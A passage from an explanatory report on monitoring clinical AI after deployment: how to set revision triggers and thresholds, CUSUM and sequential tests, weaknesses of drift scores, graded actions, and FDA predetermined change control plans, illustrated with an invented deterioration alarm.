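Even where good data exist, they are split between organizations. Pratt and Tanjaya explain that the provider of a general-purpose model may never see how its customers' applications behave, while privacy rules, contracts or competition may prevent the makers of those applications from sharing their data. They found little evidence that providers publish how people use their models, although they count Anthropic's reports as an early exception. As a result, there is much less published evidence on language models in use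 than on sepsis alarms or X-rays. The statistical methods for monitoring language models are also less developed. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* acknowledges that its framework does not yet cover changing prompts, invented answers or the feedback between a language model and the systems that use its output.

In the invented alarm example, the hospital could send the provider monthly counts, such as how many patients on each type of ward deteriorated and how many of them the alarm had flagged, without sending any patient records. In return, the provider would need to tell the hospital about failures at other hospitals. A contract can require this exchange, which is easier to negotiate before the hospital has paid.

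### From an observation to a register entry

Suppose a nurse reports that the alarm in the invented example stayed silent while a man on beta blockers, which slow the heart, got worse and went to intensive care. The nurse's report describes only one patient at this stage. Four steps turn it into an entry that other people can use.

The hospital first tries to reproduce the failure by rerunning the man's record on the same version of the system, using only the data that had arrived by that night. If the score is low again, the problem is in how the system scores such patients. If it is now high, a late result or a broken feed is the more likely cause. The hospital can run this test on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send a named patient's record to the provider. If nobody can reproduce the failure, the report should stay on file, marked as not reproduced, because the next similar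 report may include the missing detail.

Next, staff work out when the failure occurs by changing one input at a time. For example, they might raise the recorded heart rate from 85 to 115. If the score then passes the cut-off, the model plausibly relies on a fast heart rate as a warning sign, which beta blockers suppress. Staff should also test the model on patients with naturally slow heart rates. If it misses them too, an entry about beta blockers alone would be too narrow.

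To estimate how often the failure occurs, the hospital has to check everyone who might have been affected, not just the reported cases. Suppose 300 other patients deteriorated in the past year. The alarm flagged 39 of the 60 on beta blockers, a sensitivity of 65% (95% interval roughly 53% to 77%), and 199 of the other 240, or 83%. Overall sensitivity was 79%, so the ordinary monthly figure would have looked fine. The count leaves out the man who prompted the search, because including a case chosen for its failure would make sensitivity look lower than it is. If treatment prevented some deteriorations that the alarm had correctly flagged, the estimates for both groups are too low, and the entry should include this caveat.

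Finally, someone has to be responsible for the entry. Owens and colleagues describe a "responsibility vacuum", in which several professions help run an AI tool but nobody takes on the job of maintaining it. This could easily happen with the beta blocker problem, since only the provider can retrain the model and only the hospital can tell nurses to take extra observations. The hospital's clinical safety officer should be responsible for the entry until a named person at the provider accepts it in writing, and can at least make sure in the meantime that the night shift knows about beta blockers.

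## How to define a revision trigger and set its threshold

The owner of a register entry has to know when to act. Many plans provide for a review if the system's performance degrades, but don't specify how to measure performance, how large a drop triggers the review, or who will do it.

### What a usable trigger specifies

The table compares the vague promise with a complete trigger for the invented alarm.

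| Part | "Review if performance degrades" | Complete trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity or event | "Performance" | Sensitivity |
| How staff measure it | Not stated | An analyst lists the deaths and intensive care transfers on adult wards and checks which patients the alarm had flagged in the 24 hours before |
| Threshold | "Degrades" | Below 73.4% |
| Period or sample | Not stated | Each month, with at least 100 deteriorations |
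| Action | "Review" | Rerun the fixed test records, read the notes of every missed patient, report the cause |
| Who acts | Not stated | The clinical safety officer, or a named deputy |
| Deadline | Not stated | Ten working days after the month ends |

Google's engineers write similar rules for online services. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a game service that may fail on 0.1% of requests, or 1,000 in a million over four weeks. If it fails more often, the team halts all releases except urgent and security fixes until the service is back within its limit. The policy lists in advance the causes that excuse the team, such as a company-wide network failure. Disputes about the calculation go to the chief technology officer, and the policy has a set date for its own revision. The hospital could copy everything except the freeze. Google freezes changes because they cause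 roughly 70% of its outages, but freezing the alarm would not fix a problem caused by a change in the ward's patients.

A trigger also needs a rule for missing data, or a broken data feed would keep it from ever being met. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, part of the international rules for banks, requires banks to compare each day's trading loss with their model's forecast. A day on which either figure is unavailable counts as a failed forecast.

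The evidence has to be kept until someone investigates. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a trial of monitoring for chest X-ray software in which the platform kept raw data for 30 days. The researchers extracted one site's data too late and lost two kinds of monitoring results for that site. The trigger in the table needs at least 45 days of storage to cover a full month and the ten working days after it.

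### Kinds of trigger

| Kind | Example for the invented alarm | First action |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of performance, overall or in a group | Sensitivity below 73.4% in a month | Investigate |
| Drift | The share of dialysis patients doubles | Measure sensitivity in that group |
| Changed component | The laboratory replaces its computer | Rerun the fixed test records before relying on the alarm |
| Incident | The alarm shows one patient's score under another's name | Suspend the same day |
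| Failed assumption | Nurses check unflagged patients less often than they did during the test | Restore the checks or restrict the alarm |
| New outside knowledge | Another hospital reports missed patients on beta blockers | Search local records for the same failure |
| Calendar | Twelve months have passed since the last full test | Repeat the test |

Rates work poorly as triggers for rare, severe harms. Suppose the alarm puts a score under the wrong name once in 10,000 admissions. A hospital with 10,000 admissions a year would see this about once a year, so establishing that the rate had risen could take several years and perhaps several deaths. One confirmed case should be enough to suspend the alarm, even if a nurse spotted the wrong name in time.

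If a single event is enough to suspend a system, that event has to be one that a properly working system would never cause. A missed patient does not qualify, even if the patient dies, because a properly working alarm with 80% sensitivity still misses 20 of every 100 patients who deteriorate. If 100 patients deteriorated each month, a rule that suspended the alarm after a single miss would do so almost every working day.

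Changed components and failed assumptions have a long history in aviation. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, compares AI documents with DO-330, a standard for the tools that engineers use to build and check aircraft software. It distinguishes three cases:

- If the tool, its requirements and its surroundings are all the same as before, the earlier approval still holds.
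- If only the surroundings have changed, the applicant must show that the new ones are equivalent.
- If the tool itself has changed, the applicant must work out which parts of the approval survive and renew the rest.

Zietsman concludes that approval lapses unless the applicant proves that it still holds. Pothon's practitioner's guide, *DO-330/ED-215* (2013), gives the same three cases in milder terms. If only the tool's surroundings have changed, such as the workstation it runs on, the user can do the whole assessment without the tool's developer.

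Under this approach, the hospital would treat the alarm's 80% figure as no longer valid when the laboratory's computer changes, until someone shows that the new data feed is equivalent. Hospitals change their software often, so they would need a way to dismiss trivial changes. The test in DO-330 is whether a change affects the relation between the tool's outputs and the goals it was approved for. A new login screen would not affect that relation, but a new blood analyser might.

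An assumption can also fail without any obvious event. Zietsman's example is ACAS Xu, a system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. Engineers can verify that its neural network reproduces a reference table of correct manoeuvres. But the table is based on the assumption that sensors are perfect and pilots of other aircraft cooperate. If a sensor is faulty, the network can match the table exactly and still be unsafe. Zietsman acknowledges that triggers based on assumptions are less developed than those based on events or dates. An organisation can at least list its assumptions and choose someone to check each one.

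Few people seem to define revision triggers for the written instructions they give AI systems. Zietsman examined 34 such files, and none stated when it should expire. Zietsman devised the scoring scheme and language models applied it, but an expiry condition is easy to recognise, and all five raters agreed. The sample is small, and it does not show what hospitals or banks write in their safety documents.

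The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H*, part of a 2026 American framework for assessing AI in criminal justice, covers more kinds. It calls for a yearly reassessment of systems that pose a substantial risk. It also requires the vendor to carry out a new, full assessment immediately after any of five events:

- an update changes the system's core functions or decision logic;
- someone applies the system to new uses or populations;
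- there is evidence of unexpected behaviour, systematic errors or worse performance;
- someone identifies bias or a constitutional problem;
- the relevant laws, policies or human rights conditions change.

If a system moves into the prohibited category, its use must stop at once. The actor, action and deadline are clear, but the performance trigger has no numerical threshold. A police department and its vendor could argue for months about whether a few more errors amount to evidence of degradation. The appendix advises agencies to negotiate monitoring duties in their contracts, and those contracts would be a good place to set the threshold.

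### Setting a threshold for a monthly count

Suppose the second hospital belongs to a group that uses the invented alarm at all its sites, which together confirm 100 deteriorations a month. The group expects to measure 80% sensitivity with the alarm in use. It has decided that 70% would be unacceptable, because the alarm would then miss ten more patients every month.

Even if nothing is wrong, the monthly figure will vary by chance. Its standard error, a measure of the typical variation, is

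√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.04,

or four percentage points. On a normal curve, 5% of results fall more than 1.645 standard errors below the average. A threshold with a 5% chance of a false alarm each month is therefore

0.80 − 1.645 × 0.04 = 0.734, or 73.4%.

If true sensitivity falls to 70%, the standard error becomes √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100) = 0.0458. The threshold is then 0.75 standard errors above the true figure, so about 77% of monthly results will be below it and the trigger will probably fire in the first month.

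The drawback is that the group checks every month. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46, or 46%.

This figure assumes the months are independent. If they are not, for example because a small hospital reuses some patients from the month before, *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) gives a limit that still holds. The chance of at least one false alarm over a series of checks is at most the number of checks times the chance of a false alarm at each check, so it is at most 60% here.

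Acting only below 68%, three standard errors under the expected figure, nearly eliminates false alarms, but it also delays detection.

| Act below | False alarm in a month | False alarm in a year | Catches a fall to 70% in the first month | Within three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73.4% | 5% | 46% | 77% | 99% |
| 68% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 33% | 70% |

The choice of threshold depends on the consequences of each mistake. If the trigger leads staff to spend two days reading patients' notes, one false trigger every 20 months is better than missing ten more patients a month. If it leads them to switch the alarm off, a false trigger leaves every ward without the alarm, so the lower threshold makes more sense.

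Only more data can reduce both errors at once. To limit each to 5%, the group needs about 200 deteriorations, or two months of data. The second hospital alone, with perhaps 25 a month, would need eight months. If it instead checked every month, using a threshold with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would catch the fall in a given month only about a third of the time.

A very large sample causes the opposite problem. With 10,000 deteriorations, the same formula puts the threshold at 79.3%, so the trigger would fire on a drop too small to matter. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* therefore recommends first deciding on clinical grounds how large a drop to tolerate, then testing whether the real drop is larger.

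All these figures depend on the expected 80%, which may be wrong for a new site. If the group's true starting point is 77%, the trigger will fire in about 20% of months even though performance has not worsened. Treatment prompted by the alarm can also lower the apparent sensitivity. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) proposes a chart for this situation that keeps re-estimating the starting performance from past data. A simpler approach is to measure a local baseline in the first few months and set the threshold from that.

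### Adding up evidence with a CUSUM chart

Restarting the count each month discards information from earlier months. Three monthly results of 74% in a row would not meet the 73.4% trigger. Together, they mean the alarm detected 222 of 300 patients, and an alarm with 80% sensitivity would detect 222 or fewer less than 1% of the time.

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, carries the evidence forward. It updates a running total after every confirmed deterioration:

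1. Start at zero.
2. If the alarm missed the patient, add ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.405. A miss is 1.5 times as likely at 70% sensitivity as at 80%, and 0.405 is the logarithm of 1.5.
3. If the alarm detected the patient, add ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.134, because a detection is slightly less likely at 70% than at 80%.
4. If the total is below zero, set it back to zero.
5. Act when the total reaches a height chosen in advance.

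Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, so the total measures how strongly the recent results favour 70% over 80%. Without the floor at zero, a good year would build up a large negative total, and a later decline would go unnoticed until it had cancelled that total.

For ten invented patients, the chart would run like this:

| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
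|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Detected | Missed | Detected | Missed | Missed | Detected | Detected | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| Total | 0 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 1.08 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 1.09 | 1.49 |

After five misses in ten patients, the total is still far below a typical action height of 4, even though that miss rate looks alarming. The total tends to fall by 0.026 per patient at 80% sensitivity, so it keeps returning to zero, and tends to rise by 0.028 per patient at 70%.

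A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The table gives approximate averages for the hypothetical alarm, assuming the total is zero when sensitivity falls.

| Height | Between false alarms at 80% sensitivity | Delay after a fall to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 800 patients, or 8 months | 80 patients |
| 4 | 2,400 patients, or 2 years | 115 patients |
| 5 | 6,900 patients, or nearly 6 years | 150 patients |

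As the height rises, the false-alarm interval grows much faster than the delay. The monthly 73.4% threshold gives a false alarm every 20 months on average and detects the fall after about 130 patients. For a gradual problem like this, a height of 4 is only slightly better. The advantage is much larger for a sudden failure. If a faulty data feed cut sensitivity to 20%, the chart would reach 4 after about 14 patients, or four days, while the monthly count would not be checked until the end of the month.

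*KAISEN* (2026) measured the trade-off between false alarms and missed or delayed detections on risk models for 16 diseases, with three runs per disease and an artificial shift halfway through each run. Doubling the threshold from four to eight standard deviations cut false alarms from 59 to 11. The number of shifts detected fell only from 41 to 38 of 48, but the median delay rose from zero to two monitoring periods. All 59 false alarms at the lower threshold came from 11 of the 48 runs, so an average can hide a few models that set off alarms repeatedly. A hospital should therefore test its chart on its own past records before relying on a published threshold.

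The alarm also misses some groups of patients more often than others. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a package for monitoring hospital outcomes that can adjust the chart for each patient's expected risk. A miss in one of these groups then counts as weaker evidence of decline than an unexpected miss. The adjustment could also hide a known weakness, so dialysis patients should still have their own trigger.

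### Tests that allow constant checking

A CUSUM chart will eventually give a false alarm even if the system never changes. Some newer tests limit the chance of ever giving a false alarm, no matter how often staff look. One version for the invented alarm starts at 1, multiplies that number by 1.5 for every miss and by 0.875 for every detection, and signals if the number reaches 100. If sensitivity stays at 80% or better, the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%. Statisticians call this betting against the claim that the system is fine, because the number behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game.

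*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proposes such a rule for AI agents. After each search or tool call, the software can check the evidence gathered so far, then stop the agent, make it search again or pass the task to a person before the agent gives a risky answer.

*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) estimates the delay by dividing the logarithm of the action level by the average evidence per observation. With an action level of 100 and average evidence of 0.05, the delay is ln(100)/0.05, or about 92 observations. For the invented alarm, where each patient contributes an average of 0.028, it is about 163 patients, or seven weeks.

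That estimate assumes sensitivity has already fallen when the test starts. If sensitivity held up for a year first, the number would be so close to zero that a fall to 70% would take about another year to detect. Staff can restart the test every few months, but each restart adds another 1% chance of a false alarm. For a system meant to run for years, a CUSUM chart is usually more practical.

Recent research also covers outcomes that arrive late or never. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) surveys methods that allow for delayed outcomes, combine true outcomes with estimated ones, or use signs of drift to decide how many cases to audit. Not all of these methods are ready for routine use. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) monitors proxy measures until the outcomes arrive, but it compares them with fixed thresholds once a day.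 It leaves sequential tests to future work because nobody has settled how to calibrate them for several proxies at once.

### Small groups and many measures

Small groups provide little data for a separate trigger. Suppose ten dialysis patients deteriorate each month and the alarm should detect 80% of them. A trigger set at five or fewer detections would fire in about 3% of months if the alarm were still detecting 80%, but in only 15% of months if detection had fallen to 70%. A CUSUM chart with a height of 4 would take almost a year to detect that fall.

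The hospital can accept a lower height for such a group if the first action is only to read the notes of the missed patients. It can also pool data with other hospitals, or look only for a larger fall. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used CUSUM charts in a simulation to detect changes in a group's share of patients. This method needs no outcome data, so staff can learn early that a group the system handles badly is growing.

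Watching many groups makes false alarms more likely. If the hospital group tracks 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there will be at least one false alarm in 64% of months. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of measures. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses it when comparing each patient group with everyone else. For the invented alarm, the correction reduces each measure's false-alarm chance to 0.25% by lowering the threshold to 68.8%. The chance of detecting a fall to 70% in any given month then drops from 77% to 39%.

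*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring* recommends methods that limit the share of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of even one false alarm. This suits a hospital that can investigate a few false alarms. The hospital can also use fewer measures, since five groups with known reasons for concern probably deserve more attention than 50 chosen only because the software could count them.

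### Why drift scores make weak triggers

Many organisations monitor inputs with the population stability index (PSI), a measure from credit scoring. It divides a variable into ranges and compares the share of records in each range now (p) with the earlier share (q):

PSI = sum of (p − q) × ln(p/q).

If nothing has changed, the index is zero apart from sampling noise. By convention, a value of about 0.2 counts as a serious shift. That cut-off is not directly tied to harm, as two changes on the invented wards show. If the share of women rises from 50% to 75%, the index is 0.27 and the trigger is met, even if the alarm works equally well for women and men. If the share of dialysis patients rises from 2% to 6%, the index is only 0.05, although three times as many patients are now in a group the alarm often misses.

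The index also depends on sample size. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, drew daily batches for 30 days from an unchanging dataset with 14 variables. At the 0.2 cut-off, batches of 50 records set off an alarm on all 30 days, batches of 100 on 29 days, and batches of 200 on fewer than two. Batches of 300 or more set off none. This is partly because, with ten ranges and no real change, the index averages about nine divided by the batch size, or 0.18 for 50 records.

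The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions, gave false alarms on an average of fewer than 0.5 days out of 30. Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction sharply reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed counts are the same with and without it, so this experiment is poor evidence for the correction.

A sample can also be too small to set off a drift trigger. In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) tested a drift score on patients from two hospitals, with a threshold of 0.30. With 100 patients per batch, the score always ranked batches from the other hospital above batches from the same one, but never reached 0.30. With 200 patients it reached the threshold 11% of the time, and with 500 it always did. There were no false alarms at any size. Staff should therefore set a minimum batch size for a drift trigger and calibrate its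 threshold for that size.

Some methods are designed to respond only to harmful drift. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* offers statistical guarantees for one such method, but the guarantees depend on assumptions, and the method's detection rate varied noticeably between runs. Until such methods have a longer record, staff should treat a drift score as a reason to measure sensitivity, and use that measurement to decide whether to restrict the system.

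### Graded actions

Banking regulators publish the odds behind one of their thresholds. A bank's model forecasts a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days, or about 2.5 days in 250. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* shows what happens if a regulator rejects models with too many exceptions, which are days when the loss exceeds the forecast. In this table, losses exceed the poor model's forecast on 3% of days.

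| Reject at | Rejects an accurate model | Accepts the poor model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more exceptions | 10.8% | 12.8% |
| 7 or more exceptions | 1.4% | 37.5% |

No single cut-off can reliably catch all the inaccurate models that matter while rarely flagging accurate ones, so the committee created three zones. Four or fewer exceptions put a model in the green zone, which carries no penalty. Five to nine put it in the amber zone, where the bank must hold more capital and can present further evidence about its model. Ten or more put it in the red zone, because an accurate model would almost never produce so many. The capital requirement then rises automatically, or the regulator may forbid the model.

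The hospital group could set up its own zones:

- Investigate if sensitivity is below 73.4% in one month.
- Restrict the alarm to the wards where it still works well if sensitivity is below 73.4% for two months running. This happens by chance in about 3% of years and catches a fall to 70% within two months about 60% of the time.
- Suspend the alarm after an event that should never happen, or if the investigation finds that it is doing more harm than good.

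The last condition is not a sensitivity figure because an alarm that catches 65% of deteriorating patients may still be better than no alarm, provided that nurses know how far to trust it. Suspension makes sense if the ward has a better alternative, or if false reassurance leads nurses to neglect patients.

The group also needs a rule for ending a restriction, or managers will face pressure to lift it after one better month. Under Basel's rules, a trading desk can lose the right to use its model because the model misstates the desk's profits and losses. To regain that right, the desk must return to the green zone on the profit-and-loss test and meet the limit on exceptions over the past 12 months.

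*AEGIS* also applies grades to software updates. In its sepsis example, the rules reject a new version if its sensitivity is below 65% on a fixed set of test patients. They send it to clinicians if its sensitivity is between 65% and 66%, or more than 1.5 points below the original version's 72.3%. One version scored 70.2%, above the 65% minimum, but went to clinicians because it had lost 2.1 points. Moderate drift leads to approval with extra monitoring.

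A separate alarm covers the version already in use. In one test, the incoming data changed so much that the old version was at risk, while the new version passed. The system both approved the update and raised the alarm, which is sensible because a danger in the old version is a reason to install a good replacement sooner. In another test, the new version's sensitivity fell to 42.8% while the old version was also failing, so the hospital would have had no safe version to install. Afdideh and colleagues built these tests to exercise each rule and call the thresholds illustrative. The results show that the logic works, but not that patients would benefit.

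### Gaming, surprises and quiet loosening

People can game a fixed threshold. The provider of the invented alarm could meet any minimum sensitivity by lowering the cut-off until the alarm flags nearly everyone, so the trigger should be paired with a limit on false alarms. Staff can also avoid the trigger by excluding cases. If the alarm flagged 70 of 100 deteriorating patients, the trigger is met. But if someone removes six missed patients because their outcomes were "unclear", the result rises to 70 of 94, or 74.5%, and nobody has to act.

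It helps to write down the definitions and to count unclear cases as misses. Someone who isn't responsible for the alarm's success should do the counting. Hiding the test records from the provider makes it harder to tune the system to the test. *AEGIS* uses a fixed test set that can't be used for training or tuning. Even with hidden records, a provider that submits many versions learns a little from each pass or failure, so the hospital should replace some of the records from time to time.

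Fixed triggers also miss problems nobody foresaw. Zietsman accepts this and says people should extend the document when experience reveals a new problem. That works only if somebody has a duty to respond before a suitable trigger exists. The Council on Criminal Justice's reference to "unexpected behaviors" could serve as a general clause for such cases, but it is vague enough to allow delay. The hospital can make the procedure precise even though it can't describe the failure in advance. For instance, any clinician may report behaviour that seems unsafe, and the safety officer must reply in writing within two working days and may suspend the alarm. If the report is sound, it is added to the register, perhaps with its own trigger.

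Thresholds can loosen without anyone deciding to accept worse performance. In the brain-tumour example in *AEGIS*, a model outlines tumours on scans and is scored from 0 to 1 on how well its outlines overlap with those drawn by experts. Each new version had to match the last approved one. The eighth version scored 0.723 against 0.742, so it failed, as did the next four. Afdideh and colleagues calculated that a tolerance just above 0.019 would have approved all five, because each approved version becomes the standard for the next. The last of them scored 0.698, a total loss of 0.044, more than twice the tolerance. Comparing each version with a fixed reference prevents small losses from adding up indefinitely.

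Sometimes a hospital should loosen a threshold, for example when staff who have investigated three false alarms in a year find that the original 80% was never realistic for their patients. The hospital should record the old and new thresholds, the reason, the date and who approved the change. The approver's budget or reputation should not depend on keeping the alarm running. Basel's rules enforce a similar requirement on banks, which must document and explain every exception and may disregard one only on narrow grounds, with evidence, and if the regulator does not object. For the first few months after a change, the hospital can keep calculating the old trigger alongside the new one. If only the old trigger is met, the approver has to explain in writing why no action is needed.

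## How the US regulator approves changes to medical AI in advance

A trigger may lead a hospital to conclude that its alarm needs retraining. In the United States, the maker of a medical device often can't simply install the retrained version, because the FDA authorised the old one. To avoid a fresh review each time, the maker can include a predetermined change control plan in its first application. The plan describes future changes, which the FDA can approve together with the device. It covers permitted changes much more thoroughly than the conditions under which the maker must make one.

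### Why improvements have to wait

Nearly all medical AI reaches the American market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026, 96.2% of them through this route. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA generally requires a further submission for changes to a device already on sale. Small changes are exempt unless they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and retraining a model can easily have such an effect.

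*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) found that the median 510(k) review took 151 days for devices authorised in 2024. A company that retrained its model every three months would submit the second version before it received a decision on the first. Saving up improvements for one large submission, or leaving the model alone, would be easier. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that such bottlenecks can delay improvements that would help patients. If the maker of the invented alarm found a way to catch more dialysis patients, hospitals might have to keep using the weaker version for another five months.

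The review is justified because a retrained model can be worse than the old one. A change control plan moves the review earlier, so that the FDA judges the method of changing the device instead of each result. The agency proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August of that year. It recommends the same three parts for a plan as the FDA's December 2024 text, which contains the agency's worked examples. *RA/QA News Roll* (2025), from the industry newsletter The FDA Group, reported that the update removed references to Biden-era AI policy. The guidance is not binding, and FDA staff stressed in a January 2025 webinar that plans are optional. The European AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider defines in advance.

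### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists the changes the maker plans to make. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes that the maker can test, and each must keep the device within its intended use. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or a person will carry out each update, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

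The modification protocol explains how the maker will handle data, retrain the model, test its performance and release the update for each change. The maker sets the acceptance criteria beforehand and keeps the test data away from the developers. It compares each new version with both the original device and the version it would replace, which guards against the gradual loss of accuracy that Afdideh and colleagues demonstrated. If a version fails, the maker records the failure and does not release it.

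As an exception to that last rule, the maker may test again if it investigates a failed test and finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. This is reasonable if someone loaded the wrong file. But a maker that looks for excuses after every failure, and never questions a success, will eventually get a poor version through by luck.

The impact assessment describes the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and what all of them together would do to the device. In a plan for the invented alarm, the three parts might look like this:

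| Part | Sample content for the invented alarm |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the model with more records of dialysis patients, at most twice a year; every hospital gets the same version |
| Modification protocol | Test on records that the developers have never seen; release only if sensitivity in dialysis patients is significantly above 62%, overall sensitivity is no more than five points below the original 80%, and false alarms have not increased |
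| Impact assessment | Nurses get earlier warning about dialysis patients; the model may become less accurate for other patients with abnormal blood results, so the protocol tests them separately |

If the maker follows the plan, it can release the new version without another submission. It still has to document the change, update the labelling and inform users. If it makes a significant change outside the plan, or makes a planned change in a way the plan doesn't describe, it will probably need a new submission. Selling the device without one can break the law, and the FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan itself generally requires a submission too, so a maker can't loosen an acceptance criterion after a disappointing test.

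### The FDA's worked examples

One of the FDA's hypothetical devices closely resembles the invented alarm. It analyses intensive care patients' signals, such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects that a patient is becoming unstable. The maker plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The retrained device's sensitivity has to stay within a stated margin of the original's.

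In the first scenario, the retrained model gives significantly fewer false alarms and its sensitivity stays within the margin. The maker followed the protocol, so it may release the new version without asking the FDA again.

Staying within a margin takes more than a good score. Suppose the original sensitivity is 80%, the margin is five points, and the new version detects 79% of the deteriorating patients in the test. The maker has to show that the true figure is unlikely to be below 75%. With 100 deteriorating patients, the lower 95% limit is

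0.79 − 1.645 × √(0.79 × 0.21 / 100) = 0.723,

or 72.3%, so the version fails. With 400 patients and the same score, the limit is 75.6%, and it passes. (This treats the original 80% as exact. A real test would compare both versions on the same patients.) The FDA's example has letters in place of the baseline and the margin, so it gives no hint of how large a margin the agency would accept.

In the second scenario, the retrained model has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as before, but it can now predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to advertise this. The FDA requires a new submission because the plan did not include that claim or any method for testing it. The retrained model also missed the plan's target of reducing false alarms, but the FDA bases its answer on the new claim.

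The maker may have found something useful, but a test of how well the device detects present instability can't show how well it predicts future instability. If the alarm sounds an hour before a patient's blood pressure drops, the old test might count it as a false alarm. A test of prediction would have to define how early a warning can come and still count as correct. Nurses would also need to know whether an alarm means "act now" or "watch this patient".

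In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings plans to retrain it for patients with a particular condition, for whom the maker previously had too little data. When the maker retrains the software, it has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding the right answer in each case) from the one in the plan. The FDA requires a new submission even though the plan included the retraining.

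As the competing definitions of sepsis showed, the same model can look better or worse depending on the reference standard. A maker that could choose the standard after retraining could pass a version that would otherwise fail. Fixing the standard in advance prevents this, but it can also make a plan unusable through no fault of the maker, for example if doctors adopt a new definition of the disease.

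The other examples draw the line in similar places.

| Hypothetical device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Software that analyses pictures of skin lesions | Use with two more smartphones whose cameras meet the stated minimum | Use with a heat-sensing camera; a version for patients instead of doctors |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity; use with more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung |
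| Imaging system that highlights possible cancers | Faster detection, if accuracy stays above a stated level | Use on a new group of patients; a different dose of the imaging drug |

### A real update made under a plan

Fibresolve is an AI system that examines chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its developers describe an update in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026). The first version used only the scan, and the second also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath). If the breathing test is missing, the system uses the first version.

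The protocol required the new version to meet the original's minimums, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. (Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the system correctly clears.) The new version also had to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the old one on either measure. The developers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. The 95% interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so the new version passed easily but may be no better than the old one.

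The 10-point margin was generous. The first version detected 34 of the 83 patients, and a loss of 10 points would mean missing about eight of those 34. Judging by the width of the interval, a version about five points worse would probably also have passed. The developers based the margin on the statistical uncertainty in the first version's results, which doesn't establish that doctors would accept the loss.

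Reusing the same patients' data makes the comparison more precise, and none of these patients were in the training data. When makers plan to reuse test data, the FDA asks how they will keep developers from learning too much about it.

The update did not fix the system's most obvious weakness. Among patients whose lung capacity was still fairly normal, both versions detected only 11.8% of cases. An update can therefore meet every criterion in a plan without improving the worst limitation in the register, and the entry for that limitation should stay open.

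### Permission to change, without a duty to change

A plan permits a maker to change its device, but the FDA states that a maker does not violate its plan by choosing not to make the changes in it. So if the maker of the invented alarm had permission to retrain the model for dialysis patients, it could leave the model unchanged for years without violating the plan.

In the main text of its guidance, the FDA asks makers to identify what would lead them to retrain, such as a certain quantity of new data or an observed drift, and what would lead them to start a performance test. These triggers start work on a new version, but they don't determine what should happen to the version already in use.

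In the main text, the FDA also asks the maker to describe its surveillance after release, which may include monitoring in real use and notices to users if the device does not work as intended. In an appendix, it asks more pointedly how the maker will respond to unexpectedly poor performance or to risks it did not know about, and whether there will be criteria or a plan for rolling back an update, "if applicable". A maker could answer every question in the appendix sensibly without giving any numbers. The FDA describes the questions as examples and accepts that not every one will apply to every device.

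The difference matters most when the current version is getting worse and no replacement passes the test. The protocol then correctly prevents the maker from releasing a bad update, but the hospital is left with the failing version. Afdideh and colleagues tested such a case. A complete plan for the invented alarm would need one more sentence, such as "If sensitivity stays below 73.4% for two months and no new version has passed, the maker tells every hospital within five days to restrict the alarm."

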